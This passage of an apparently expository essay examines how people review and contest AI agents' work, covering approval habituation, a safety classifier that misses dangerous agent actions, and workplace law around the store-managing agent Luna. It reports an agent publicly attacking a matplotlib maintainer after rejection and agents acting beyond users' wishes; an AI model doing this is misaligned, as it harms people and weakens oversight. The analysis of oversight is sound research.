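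The same problem would arise if a company suspended a disputed change during a review. In the rota example, someone would have to remove the agent's permission to edit the policy until the reviewer had decided, because instructing the agent to leave the old policy in place would not be enough.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on how people review agents' code comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers mainly use a subset from projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests in this subset. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of them and Anthropic's Claude Code only 459, so overall averages mostly describe Codex.

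Reviewers reject a large share of agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests (61%) were merged in projects with at least 500 stars. The acceptance rate depends heavily on the agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an average of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot, with documentation accepted more often than most other work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of the bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude.

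*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two comparisons in which agents' pull requests had a lower acceptance rate than people's. The first compared agents and people in the same popular projects. The second compared pull requests that developers made with Claude Code to those the same developers wrote themselves for the same projects. The second is more informative because it rules out the explanation that agents work for weaker developers.

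The number of rejections shows that review of agents' code is more than a formality, but a rejection does not always mean that someone examined the code and found it inadequate. In one of the studies that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes, most rejections occurred because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it was a duplicate, or its builds or tests failed. Another found that most rejected pull requests closed without any comments on specific lines. *AIDev* (2026), the paper that presents the dataset, lists 28,875 reviews and 19,450 line comments for the smaller set, which is on average less than one of each per pull request.

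Some of those reviewers are also software. Of the 11,048 pull requests in the 500-star projects, 1,249 had no human comments. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt these agents.

All of this evidence comes from public projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Acceptance rates inside companies could well be higher, because an employee who rejects the work of a manager's agent has to keep working with that manager, while a volunteer can reject a stranger's pull request without personal consequences.

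### Approval under volume

Reviewers seem to become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer line comments. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, which makes improvements in the agents a less likely explanation. The pull requests did not get smaller either. Reviews took several times longer to arrive, which suggests that queues were growing. Reviewers may instead have learned which changes they could safely approve, and only checking the approved code for errors would show whether they had.

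In its manual mode, Claude Code asks its operator for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that operators accept 93% of these requests, and *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* gives a later figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that operators approve requests carelessly, since nearly all the requests may be harmless.

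In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. The testers were working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers might be more careful with their own systems. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more alert. Anthropic published the result when it made automatic approval the default, so it also had a product decision to justify.

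In that automatic mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky action may proceed. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

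The classifier mainly protects the operator and only partly protects coworkers. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The default rules block changes to shared resources the agent did not create, but users can edit those rules. Edits to files inside the project bypass the classifier because people can review them later through version control. That leaves code reviewers to check these edits, and their attention may be declining for the same reasons.

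Experienced operators also change how they supervise. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as people letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise one's own work, but it gives colleagues no protection, because only the person watching the session can interrupt, and the consequences for another team may not look unusual to that person.

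An approval is a review only if the reviewer understood the change well enough to have refused it. Many approvals fail this test when reviewers face a heavy volume of requests, though this seems to be due more to the number and type of decisions than to people's unwillingness to say no. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste, or how easy a plan is to change. Even so, a manager is more likely to think properly about whether ten engineers should cover half of all nights than about an edit to line 212 of a policy file.

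One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Incentives can also weaken review, because an engineer whose manager counts reviews has a reason to finish them quickly. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in October 2026 in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), acknowledges that teams had used counts of code changes and reviews to measure performance. The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" but adds that they still correlate well with the results that matter.

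A company should therefore not treat an engineer's approval as an answer to someone else's objection. If the support worker at the bank complains about the two-minute logout, a developer's approval of the pull request does not resolve the complaint. The developer probably checked that the timer worked, and may never have considered how much time customers need.

### Whether an agent should have standing

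In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent proposed a small edit to speed up some of the code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his own position, and linked to the post from the pull request. It later posted an apology. The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously and denied having told it to attack Shambaugh.

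The agent complained that maintainers should judge the code, not who wrote it. That would have been a reasonable argument if the task's only purpose had been to speed up the library, but the maintainers also wanted newcomers to learn from simple tasks, and they had to consider how much a few volunteers could review if agents submitted work in bulk. Those were decisions about how to run their own project. An experienced programmer turned away from a beginner's task would have had no right of appeal either.

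None of the grounds for standing fits an agent well. An agent has authority or a duty to check only if an organization gives it one. It could represent its operator, but then the operator has standing. It would be an affected party only if it had interests that a rejection could harm. An angry blog post by an agent is not good evidence of such interests, because a language model can produce a convincing grievance whether or not it has one.

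Evidence is the exception, and a company should not ignore it because it came from an agent. An agent could have spotted the error in the on-call ranking just as the colleague in finance did. The company can accept evidence from agents and still require a named employee to adopt the objection before a review begins. That employee would judge whether the objection was worth a reviewer's time, which would keep one agent from filing hundreds of them in an afternoon. The employee would also be answerable if the objection turned into a personal attack.

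GitHub's new approval setting lets an agent's approval count towards accepting a change, which is arguably riskier than letting agents object. A mistaken objection takes up the time of whoever reads it, but a mistaken approval can let a harmful change through without anyone having looked at it. The case for letting agents raise problems with a change is therefore stronger than the case for counting their approvals.

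Shambaugh could not tell who was running the agent, so he had nobody to hold responsible for what it had published. A company can avoid this problem among its own staff by letting agents act or object only from accounts that identify their operators.

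## Employees' rights to challenge decisions and rules

Employees of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, have no review step, such as a pull request, where they can block Luna's changes to how they work. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened the shop in April 2026 to see how an agent would manage a real business. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and the job of hiring people, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote in a launch post quoted by Fortune (2026).

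Luna still makes many decisions about the staff without anyone's prior approval. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from two weeks after the opening, gives changes to employees' schedules as an example. When a tool breaks, Luna can refer the problem to people it calls "the Board". The post mentions no similar route for employees.

### The phone rule and the dismissal

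The stricter phone rule, which RetailWire also covered, began with camera footage of one employee. No report describes a way for that employee to dispute what the camera appeared to show, or for other employees to dispute the rule. Luna contacts the staff by email, so the employee might have been reading a message about work.

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that it had dismissed a worker on Luna's recommendation, after the worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to termination, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). But the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash*, which draws on a report in TIME, counts 27 late arrivals by staff that Luna met with "no worries".

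A staff member at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the staff member then told Luna about earlier warnings, and that Luna agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. A human team reviewed the recommendation before acting on it, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) adds that Luna thought it best for a person to break the news in a conversation.

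None of these accounts mentions a hearing, an appeal or an invitation for the worker to respond. The human review was a check on Luna's recommendation, and the company that conducted the review had also prompted the recommendation.

An appeal could have examined whether the worker was properly warned and what the grounds for dismissal were. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. That seems inconsistent with the 27 replies of "no worries", and if a formal written warning was already on file, it is odd that Luna first recommended issuing one. If the worker never received one, Andon Labs skipped a step in its own handbook. The grounds are also unclear. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes the worker buying snacks with the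 company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission, and Pirate Wires reports that behaviour other than lateness also counted. To appeal, the worker would have needed to know which behaviour led to the dismissal.

A worker's right to a review can't depend on how likely the worker is to win, because nobody knows that until someone has heard the worker's side. In this case, the dismissal may well have been right, and a fair appeal might have upheld it. The lateness left the shop closed for hours, a former colleague called the worker unreliable, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

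California gives most private employees no general right to such a hearing. Employment there is "at will" by default, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Handbooks are a partial exception. California's courts accept that an employer's written policies can form part of an implied contract, although a clear at-will statement usually defeats the claim. The worker could have argued against Andon Labs that the handbook its agent Luna had drafted promised a written warning before dismissal.

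### Six provisions and what they offer

Several newer laws deal specifically with automated decisions. In the European Union, these include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law; the AI Act, the general law on AI systems; and the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. California and Colorado have their own rules.

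| Provision | Who may invoke it | Trigger | Remedy | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person the decision is about | A decision by automated processing alone that has legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision; a complaint to a regulator or a court claim if the company refuses | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Affected workers and their representatives | An employer is about to use a high-risk AI system at work | Information that the system will be used on them | 2 December 2027 |
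| AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to the decision | A decision based on a high-risk system's output that significantly affects the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through a digital labour platform, and in some cases their representatives | A decision that an automated system took or supported | An explanation, a review with a written reply within two weeks, and correction or compensation if the decision breached the person's rights | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
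| California privacy regulations | Employees, applicants and contractors of larger businesses | A significant decision that technology makes without real human involvement | Notice, information about the decision, and in many cases an opt-out or an appeal to a person | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | A person who receives an adverse outcome | An automated system materially influenced a consequential decision | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |

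The European rules do not apply to a shop in San Francisco. But Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. Suppose both events had happened at the café.

### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It allows such decisions in a few situations, for example where a contract makes them necessary, and the person affected can then demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Almada doubted whether the article also covers decisions that software only influences. That doubt was serious because most employers can have someone approve the software's output without reviewing it.

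In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly settled when a score counts as an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which had the information, would not have made a decision.

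At the café, Mona would be in SCHUFA's position and the reviewing team would be in the bank's. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while an employer that runs its own agent can obtain the explanation itself. A 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is closer. It concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

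The late worker would probably still have no right to contest the decision under Article 22, which protects people from decisions made without human involvement. People at Andon Labs raised the problem, supplied the information about earlier warnings and pushed Luna beyond its first recommendation, so their involvement was far from symbolic. As far as anyone has reported, none of them asked why the worker was late, but Article 22 does not protect people from bad decisions by humans.

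That could change as agents need less prompting. The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If an agent notices the lateness, applies the handbook and recommends dismissal unprompted, humans do only the final review. An employer would then have to show that the reviewers looked at the evidence and could have rejected the recommendation, which Uber failed to show.

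A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned how much the person affected can find out. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she may see. The Houston teachers who challenged their automated evaluations had no comparable procedure for obtaining information the vendor kept secret.

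An adequate explanation to a dismissed café worker would have to cover the missing handbook and the staff's prompts, since both affected the result. But this right to an explanation comes with Article 22, so the worker has it only if the decision counts as automated.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but people would keep the right to contest them.

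### Explanation and review under the newer laws

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so a human reviewer does not remove the right. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant for hiring, promoting or dismissing workers, monitoring their performance and behaviour, and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that manages a café's staff fits that description well. The late worker could ask what part Mona played in the decision and what the main reasons were, and might learn whether the snacks were a factor.

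However, Article 86 gives no right to a review. A worker who finds a mistake in the explanation has to use another law to get the decision changed. Article 26(7) gives workers even less, because it only requires employers to tell them and their representatives, before the system starts, that they will be subject to it.

The EU has postponed most obligations for this kind of high-risk system, including Article 26(7), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not appear to cover, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 requires no explanation before then.

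The Platform Work Directive gives workers much stronger rights. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision breached the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. That last duty would help the team with the difficult callers, because it covers the cause of a decision as well as the decision itself.

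Only people who work through digital labour platforms benefit from the directive. A platform organizes individuals' work at a customer's request, partly by electronic means, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making to do so. A café that sells coffee over a counter is not a platform, even if an agent manages all of its work. A courier who delivers the coffee may therefore have a right to written reasons and a review within two weeks that the barista who made it lacks. This difference is hard to justify by how decisions affect the two workers. It reflects the years of disputes over couriers and drivers that preceded the directive.

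Governments also have to write the directive into national law, and had until 2 December 2026 to do so. If a government is late, a worker generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

Ordinary Swedish employment law would protect the café worker more than any of these provisions. An employer there needs objective reasons for a dismissal, must notify the worker in advance if it is based on personal conduct, and must discuss it with the worker on request. A court can declare the dismissal invalid. The employer also cannot rely solely on conduct it has known about for more than two months. This limit could matter if an agent tolerated lateness for months and then had to search its memory for the rule. The employer could hardly claim ignorance of late arrivals that its agent had responded to at the time, though the more recent ones would still count.

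### California and Colorado

KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* describes how the dismissal at Andon Market prompted warnings about "robo-bosses". California's No Robo Bosses Act would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed it in October 2025.

The state's privacy agency has instead written rules for businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers, mostly those with annual revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 people or households. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on hiring, pay, assignment of work, promotion or dismissal. A business can keep a system outside the rules by involving a person, but that person must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other relevant information,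 and have the authority to change the decision.

Meeting this test takes more than a signature. Andon Labs' staff would probably meet it in the late worker's case. The manager in the on-call example probably would not, because she approved the agent's rota after reading a summary and never looked at how it had ranked the engineers. Her company would have to tell the engineers about the system before using it and explain its output to those who asked. They might not be able to opt out, because a business can refuse opt-outs for the assignment of work if the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The engineers could reply that a ranking that counts self-clearing alerts as quick repairs does not work for its purpose. However, they could not sue over it, since only the privacy agency and the state's attorney general can enforce these rules.

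Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law covers decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so a company cannot avoid it just by adding a reviewer. A worker in the Andon Market worker's position would be more likely to have a claim in Colorado than under California's rules, and could ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But the company has to offer this only where it is commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

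Workers in both states can also use older law. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, identifies wrongful termination as the likely claim when an employer relies on AI to dismiss someone. Workers can bring this claim in court without waiting for a regulator, but they must show that the employer fired them for an unlawful reason or broke a promise, since a mistaken reason is not enough in an at-will job.

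### A rule that binds everyone

None of the six provisions clearly covers the phone rule. Article 22 concerns a decision about a particular person, but the rule applies to everybody, even though it began with footage of one worker. That worker could object to the use of the footage under another part of the GDPR, but a successful objection would leave the rule in place. Article 26(7) would have required a notice when Luna started managing the shop, but not when Luna rewrote the handbook. Under Article 86, the workers would have to show that a ban on phones significantly affects them. California's list of significant decisions does not include rules of conduct. The Platform Work Directive comes closest. It requires platforms to inform workers about their automated systems again before changes that affect working conditions, but this requirement gives workers only a right to be informed.

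The US Supreme Court has made the same distinction between individual decisions and general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that property owners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged each of them a share of the cost of paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that individual owners had no right to be heard. Justice Holmes reasoned that it is impractical to give everyone a direct say in a rule that covers more than a few people, and that they are protected instead by their power, direct or remote, over those who make the rule.

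The practical part of this reasoning applies to companies, but the part about power does not. Taxpayers in Denver could vote against the politicians responsible, but employees do not elect their managers, and those who badly need the job can't easily resign. A works council or union can give employees some of the influence they lack. Andon Market had three employees in August, and no report mentions anyone representing them.

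Discrimination law gives individuals their main existing right to challenge general rules. In the United States, a policy that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, and European law has a similar concept of indirect discrimination. *From Hire to Fire* describes the case of Derek Mobley, who was over 40 and had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday, a human resources company. A court let him pursue the claim on behalf of applicants nationwide, on the theory that the screening tools had such an unequal effect. A related right is disability accommodation. A worker with diabetes whose glucose monitor sends its readings to a phone could ask for an exception to a phone rule, but a worker who merely thinks the rule is pointless has no claim under discrimination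 law.

Employers have good reasons to resist a wider right. Someone has to set opening hours, dress codes and phone rules, and the employer bears the consequences if they are wrong. In most legal systems, the employment contract includes a duty to follow reasonable instructions. California's Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer can unilaterally end an indefinite policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as the change does not affect benefits employees have already earned. If each of 500 employees could demand a full review of every rule, managers would spend their time defending rules. A reviewer who changed a rule for one objector would also be changing it for the employees who like it.

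Consistency is another argument against giving employees a special right to appeal rules written by an AI agent. Employees have no general right to appeal a phone rule written by a human manager. The same rule is no more burdensome when an agent writes it, so it is not obvious why the author should matter.

A manager who writes a rule has at least decided to have it, and staff can ask her why. By contrast, Luna's post describes many decisions that no person considered, and nothing suggests that anyone at Andon Labs considered the phone rule before it took effect. An agent can also revise a handbook every day with almost no effort, whereas the effort involved usually limits how many rules a manager makes. Even a rule that seems trivial can later lead to someone losing their job. The lateness policy had no effect until Andon Labs prompted Luna to apply it.

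Any employee bound by a rule that an agent wrote should be able to require a named manager to either adopt it, with reasons, or withdraw it. Once a manager adopts the rule, it becomes an ordinary management decision, which the employee has no more power to challenge than any other. The manager would need to answer only once, however many employees object to the same rule. This right would do little against a manager who adopts whatever the agent proposes, but she would at least have to defend the rule under her own name.

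An employee who faces punishment under a rule, such as a warning, needs to be able to dispute the rule as well as the facts. In a comparable case, *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), a passenger prosecuted for smoking on a train wanted to argue in his defence that the railway company's smoking ban was unlawful. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed him to make the argument, although it decided that the ban was lawful. If the reviewer of a workplace disciplinary case had to accept the handbook as written, an agent could settle the outcome months earlier by editing a paragraph.

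Relying on this second route alone would be unfair, because employees could challenge a rule only by breaking it and risking a warning. Those who cannot afford to lose their jobs would obey and stay silent.

### Retaliation

A right to object does little for employees if they lose shifts for using it. This risk is unusually direct at Andon Market, where Luna sets the schedules and an employee who objects to one of Luna's rules may have to send the objection to Luna.

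Existing protections depend heavily on the kind of complaint. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including data protection law, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. If the worker later suffers a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the report was not the cause. But the worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the reported information was true. These protections would usually cover somebody who reports secret filming but not somebody who calls the phone rule petty.

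American labour law treats objections to rules differently from objections to individual decisions. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employee who objects to the phone rule on behalf of the whole staff has a good claim to protection, because the rule affects them all, but one who disputes only their own dismissal usually does not. Laws on automated decisions follow the opposite pattern, since they help people contest individual decisions but mostly don't cover rules. An American employee may therefore be protected from punishment for objecting to a rule even though nobody has a duty to review the rule.

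California also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. If the employer punishes them within 90 days, the state's labour code presumes retaliation, and the employer must offer a legitimate reason. The state's privacy law forbids retaliation against workers for using their rights under it, which will include the rights over automated decisions. The Platform Work Directive protects workers who complain and the people who oversee automated systems. A platform may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for overriding a decision. Other employers would do well to adopt the same protection for reviewers, because a reviewer who fears for her own job is unlikely to reverse a change her manager wanted.

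All these laws were written with human managers in mind, and most depend on why the employer acted, which is difficult to establish when an agent made the decision. Suppose an employee sends Luna three long messages objecting to the phone rule, and the next schedule gives that employee fewer hours. Luna had the messages when it drew up the schedule, so they may have influenced it, or sales may have been low. No person intended a punishment, and the agent's explanation may not be accurate. A worker who has to prove a motive would probably fail, but where the law makes the employer prove an innocent reason, the uncertainty counts against the employer, which chose to let an agent set the hours.

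An employer can reduce the risk by sending objections to a person and storing them where the agent can't access them. The agent might still learn of a dispute from other messages, so for a period after the objection, such as California's 90 days, someone other than the agent's operator should also approve any cut to the objector's hours or pay.

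## Objections by works councils and unions

An employee who could lose shifts for objecting may prefer to have a representative object. In much of Europe that representative is a works council, which employees elect and which the employer must by law inform and consult. In the United States it is a union, if the workplace has one.

These bodies can also object where an individual could not. Unlike an American association under the *Hunt* rule, a works council doesn't have to show that a change harmed anyone, because its complaint is that the employer didn't consult it. A council can therefore act before a change takes effect, when nobody yet knows whom it will harm. On behalf of the team with the difficult callers, a council could object that nobody consulted it before an agent started routing calls.

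The works council also makes the objection in its own name. At Infopro Digital, a French publisher of trade magazines, the works councils hired a consultancy to examine how generative AI was affecting staff. Employees contributed heavily to its two reports, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), a statement by the elected representatives. The consultancy reported to management that staff were under-informed and untrained, and no employee had to file a complaint to raise this. The representatives are more exposed than other employees, but a French employer needs the labour inspectorate's permission to dismiss one.

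### The French rulings

In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the works council before introducing new technologies or making major changes to working conditions. The employer must give the council precise written information and later explain what it did about the council's opinion, but it doesn't have to follow that opinion. If the employer skips the consultation, the council can ask a judge for an urgent order.

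The first of these disputes to involve AI reached the court in Nanterre, outside Paris. According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, a company told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several applications that used AI. The council asked for a consultation and the company refused. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. By November the council was back in court, because the company had started using the applications without waiting for the council's opinion. The company described this as a test, but on 14 February 2025 the court ruled that it was a first implementation and suspended the applications until the consultation was over.

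Infopro's managers had told their councils that generative AI was not a new technology. On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil found that it plainly was, and that tools for polishing articles, transcribing recordings and drafting text were likely to affect journalists' working conditions. CMS's *L’IA suspendue* identifies this as the first French ruling to expressly treat deploying an AI tool as introducing a new technology. The judge suspended the tools until the end of a consultation, but let the company's working groups on AI continue. SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, another statement by the representatives, puts the penalty at €1,000 for each day of non-compliance.

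France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, faced a challenge to two tools, and each side won on one of them. The order of 2 September 2025, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025), describes MedIAGen as a platform that gives staff secure access to generative AI and lets them build assistants to automate everyday tasks. About 800 employees had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to all staff. There was no evidence that it had ever consulted its works council. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout, with a penalty of €1,500 a day. She accepted that nobody yet knew how MedIAGen would affect jobs, but held that a possible effect on employees was enough to require consultation.

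The council lost on Raiponse, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. The council had given an opinion on the chatbot in 2022, and the company released a second version, which used a large language model, in March 2025. The judge found that this version mainly added topics and documents, and that the council had neither proved nor clearly alleged any new function that would affect employees. She refused to order a consultation on the new version or to suspend it. She also refused the council a €10,000 advance on damages. The council had requested a long list of documents about MedIAGen, which she refused because the MedIAGen consultation had not yet begun. A council with better evidence about a new version's functions might well have won.

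The ruling most relevant to agents came from Nanterre on 29 January 2026. CS Group, an IT company with nearly 2,000 employees in France, was replacing WHOZ, a program that stored employees' skills and generated their CVs, with two other programs. The company argued that these were not new technology because WHOZ already used AI. In *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026), the judge found no substantial difference in what the software could do. But only two business units had used WHOZ, while the replacements would cover everyone. Managers would also use the data to conduct annual reviews, assign people to projects and plan their training. The judge therefore held that the replacements introduced new technologies that affected working conditions. She ordered a consultation and suspended the deployment. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that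 effects on employees now matter more than technical novelty, and finds some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable.

Twelve days later a Paris judge ruled against a council that had appointed an outside expert on the ground that Copilot 365 was a major change to health, safety or working conditions. Copilot 365 is Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, a different product from GitHub's coding agent. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*, the judge rejected that ground because the company was only offering Copilot to volunteers in a four-month trial, and the council's fears about lost jobs and heavier workloads were hypothetical. The council had not relied on the introduction of a new technology, the argument that succeeded in Créteil, so the judge did not rule on it. CMS thinks that argument would have failed too,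 since nobody had identified a specific effect on employees. Neither Paris order exempts AI tools in general from consultation.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a works council at a specialist media company. The company had adopted a policy on using ChatGPT and given staff an in-house assistant that transcribed recordings, corrected text and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. Some employees' earlier use of AI on their own initiative made no difference.

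This is very probably the appeal from Créteil. The type of company and the tools match, and appeals from Créteil go to Paris, while those from Nanterre go to Versailles, but the summary doesn't name the company or the lower court. If it is the same case, the ruling matters more as a precedent than for its effect on Infopro's staff, because Infopro's councils had given their opinions by December 2025.

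### German co-determination

German works councils have a stronger right, known as co-determination, over a shorter list of subjects. On those subjects the employer needs the council's agreement, and if the two cannot agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides. The list includes the timing of work, so a German company with a works council could not have let an agent rewrite the on-call rota without the council's agreement, even if most of the 40 engineers preferred the new version.

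The list also includes rules on workplace conduct, but not every rule about what employees do at work counts as one. In October 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer could ban private phone use during working hours without the works council's agreement, because the ban concerned how people do their work and not how they behave towards one another. A German works council probably could not have blocked the phone rule in Andon Market's handbook.

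Employers also need the works council's agreement to introduce technical devices that can monitor employees. In January 2024 a works council relied partly on this rule when it asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used ChatGPT in a browser, through private accounts they paid for themselves, and the company could not see what they typed. The court therefore ruled against the council, holding that the company had not introduced a monitoring device and that its guidelines on using ChatGPT only regulated how people did their work.

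An employer would find it harder to defend an agent on those facts, because the agent runs on the company's systems and its logs may show who asked for what, when, and how long the work took. The employer could use those logs to monitor staff, and German courts ask whether a device is capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The German rule applies to the "introduction and use" of a device, so a works council keeps its say when an employer later uses an installed agent in a new way. French law on new technologies mentions only their introduction.

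### Bargaining in the United States

American employers have no general duty to consult their staff, but they must bargain with a union that represents their staff. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer changed its sick leave, introduced automatic wage increases and gave some employees merit raises while still negotiating with a union. The Supreme Court held that making such changes unilaterally breaches the duty to bargain, even without proof of bad faith. An employer has to negotiate until the two sides agree or reach a deadlock, and after a deadlock it may impose its last offer. If it acts too soon, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this law, can order it to restore the old terms.

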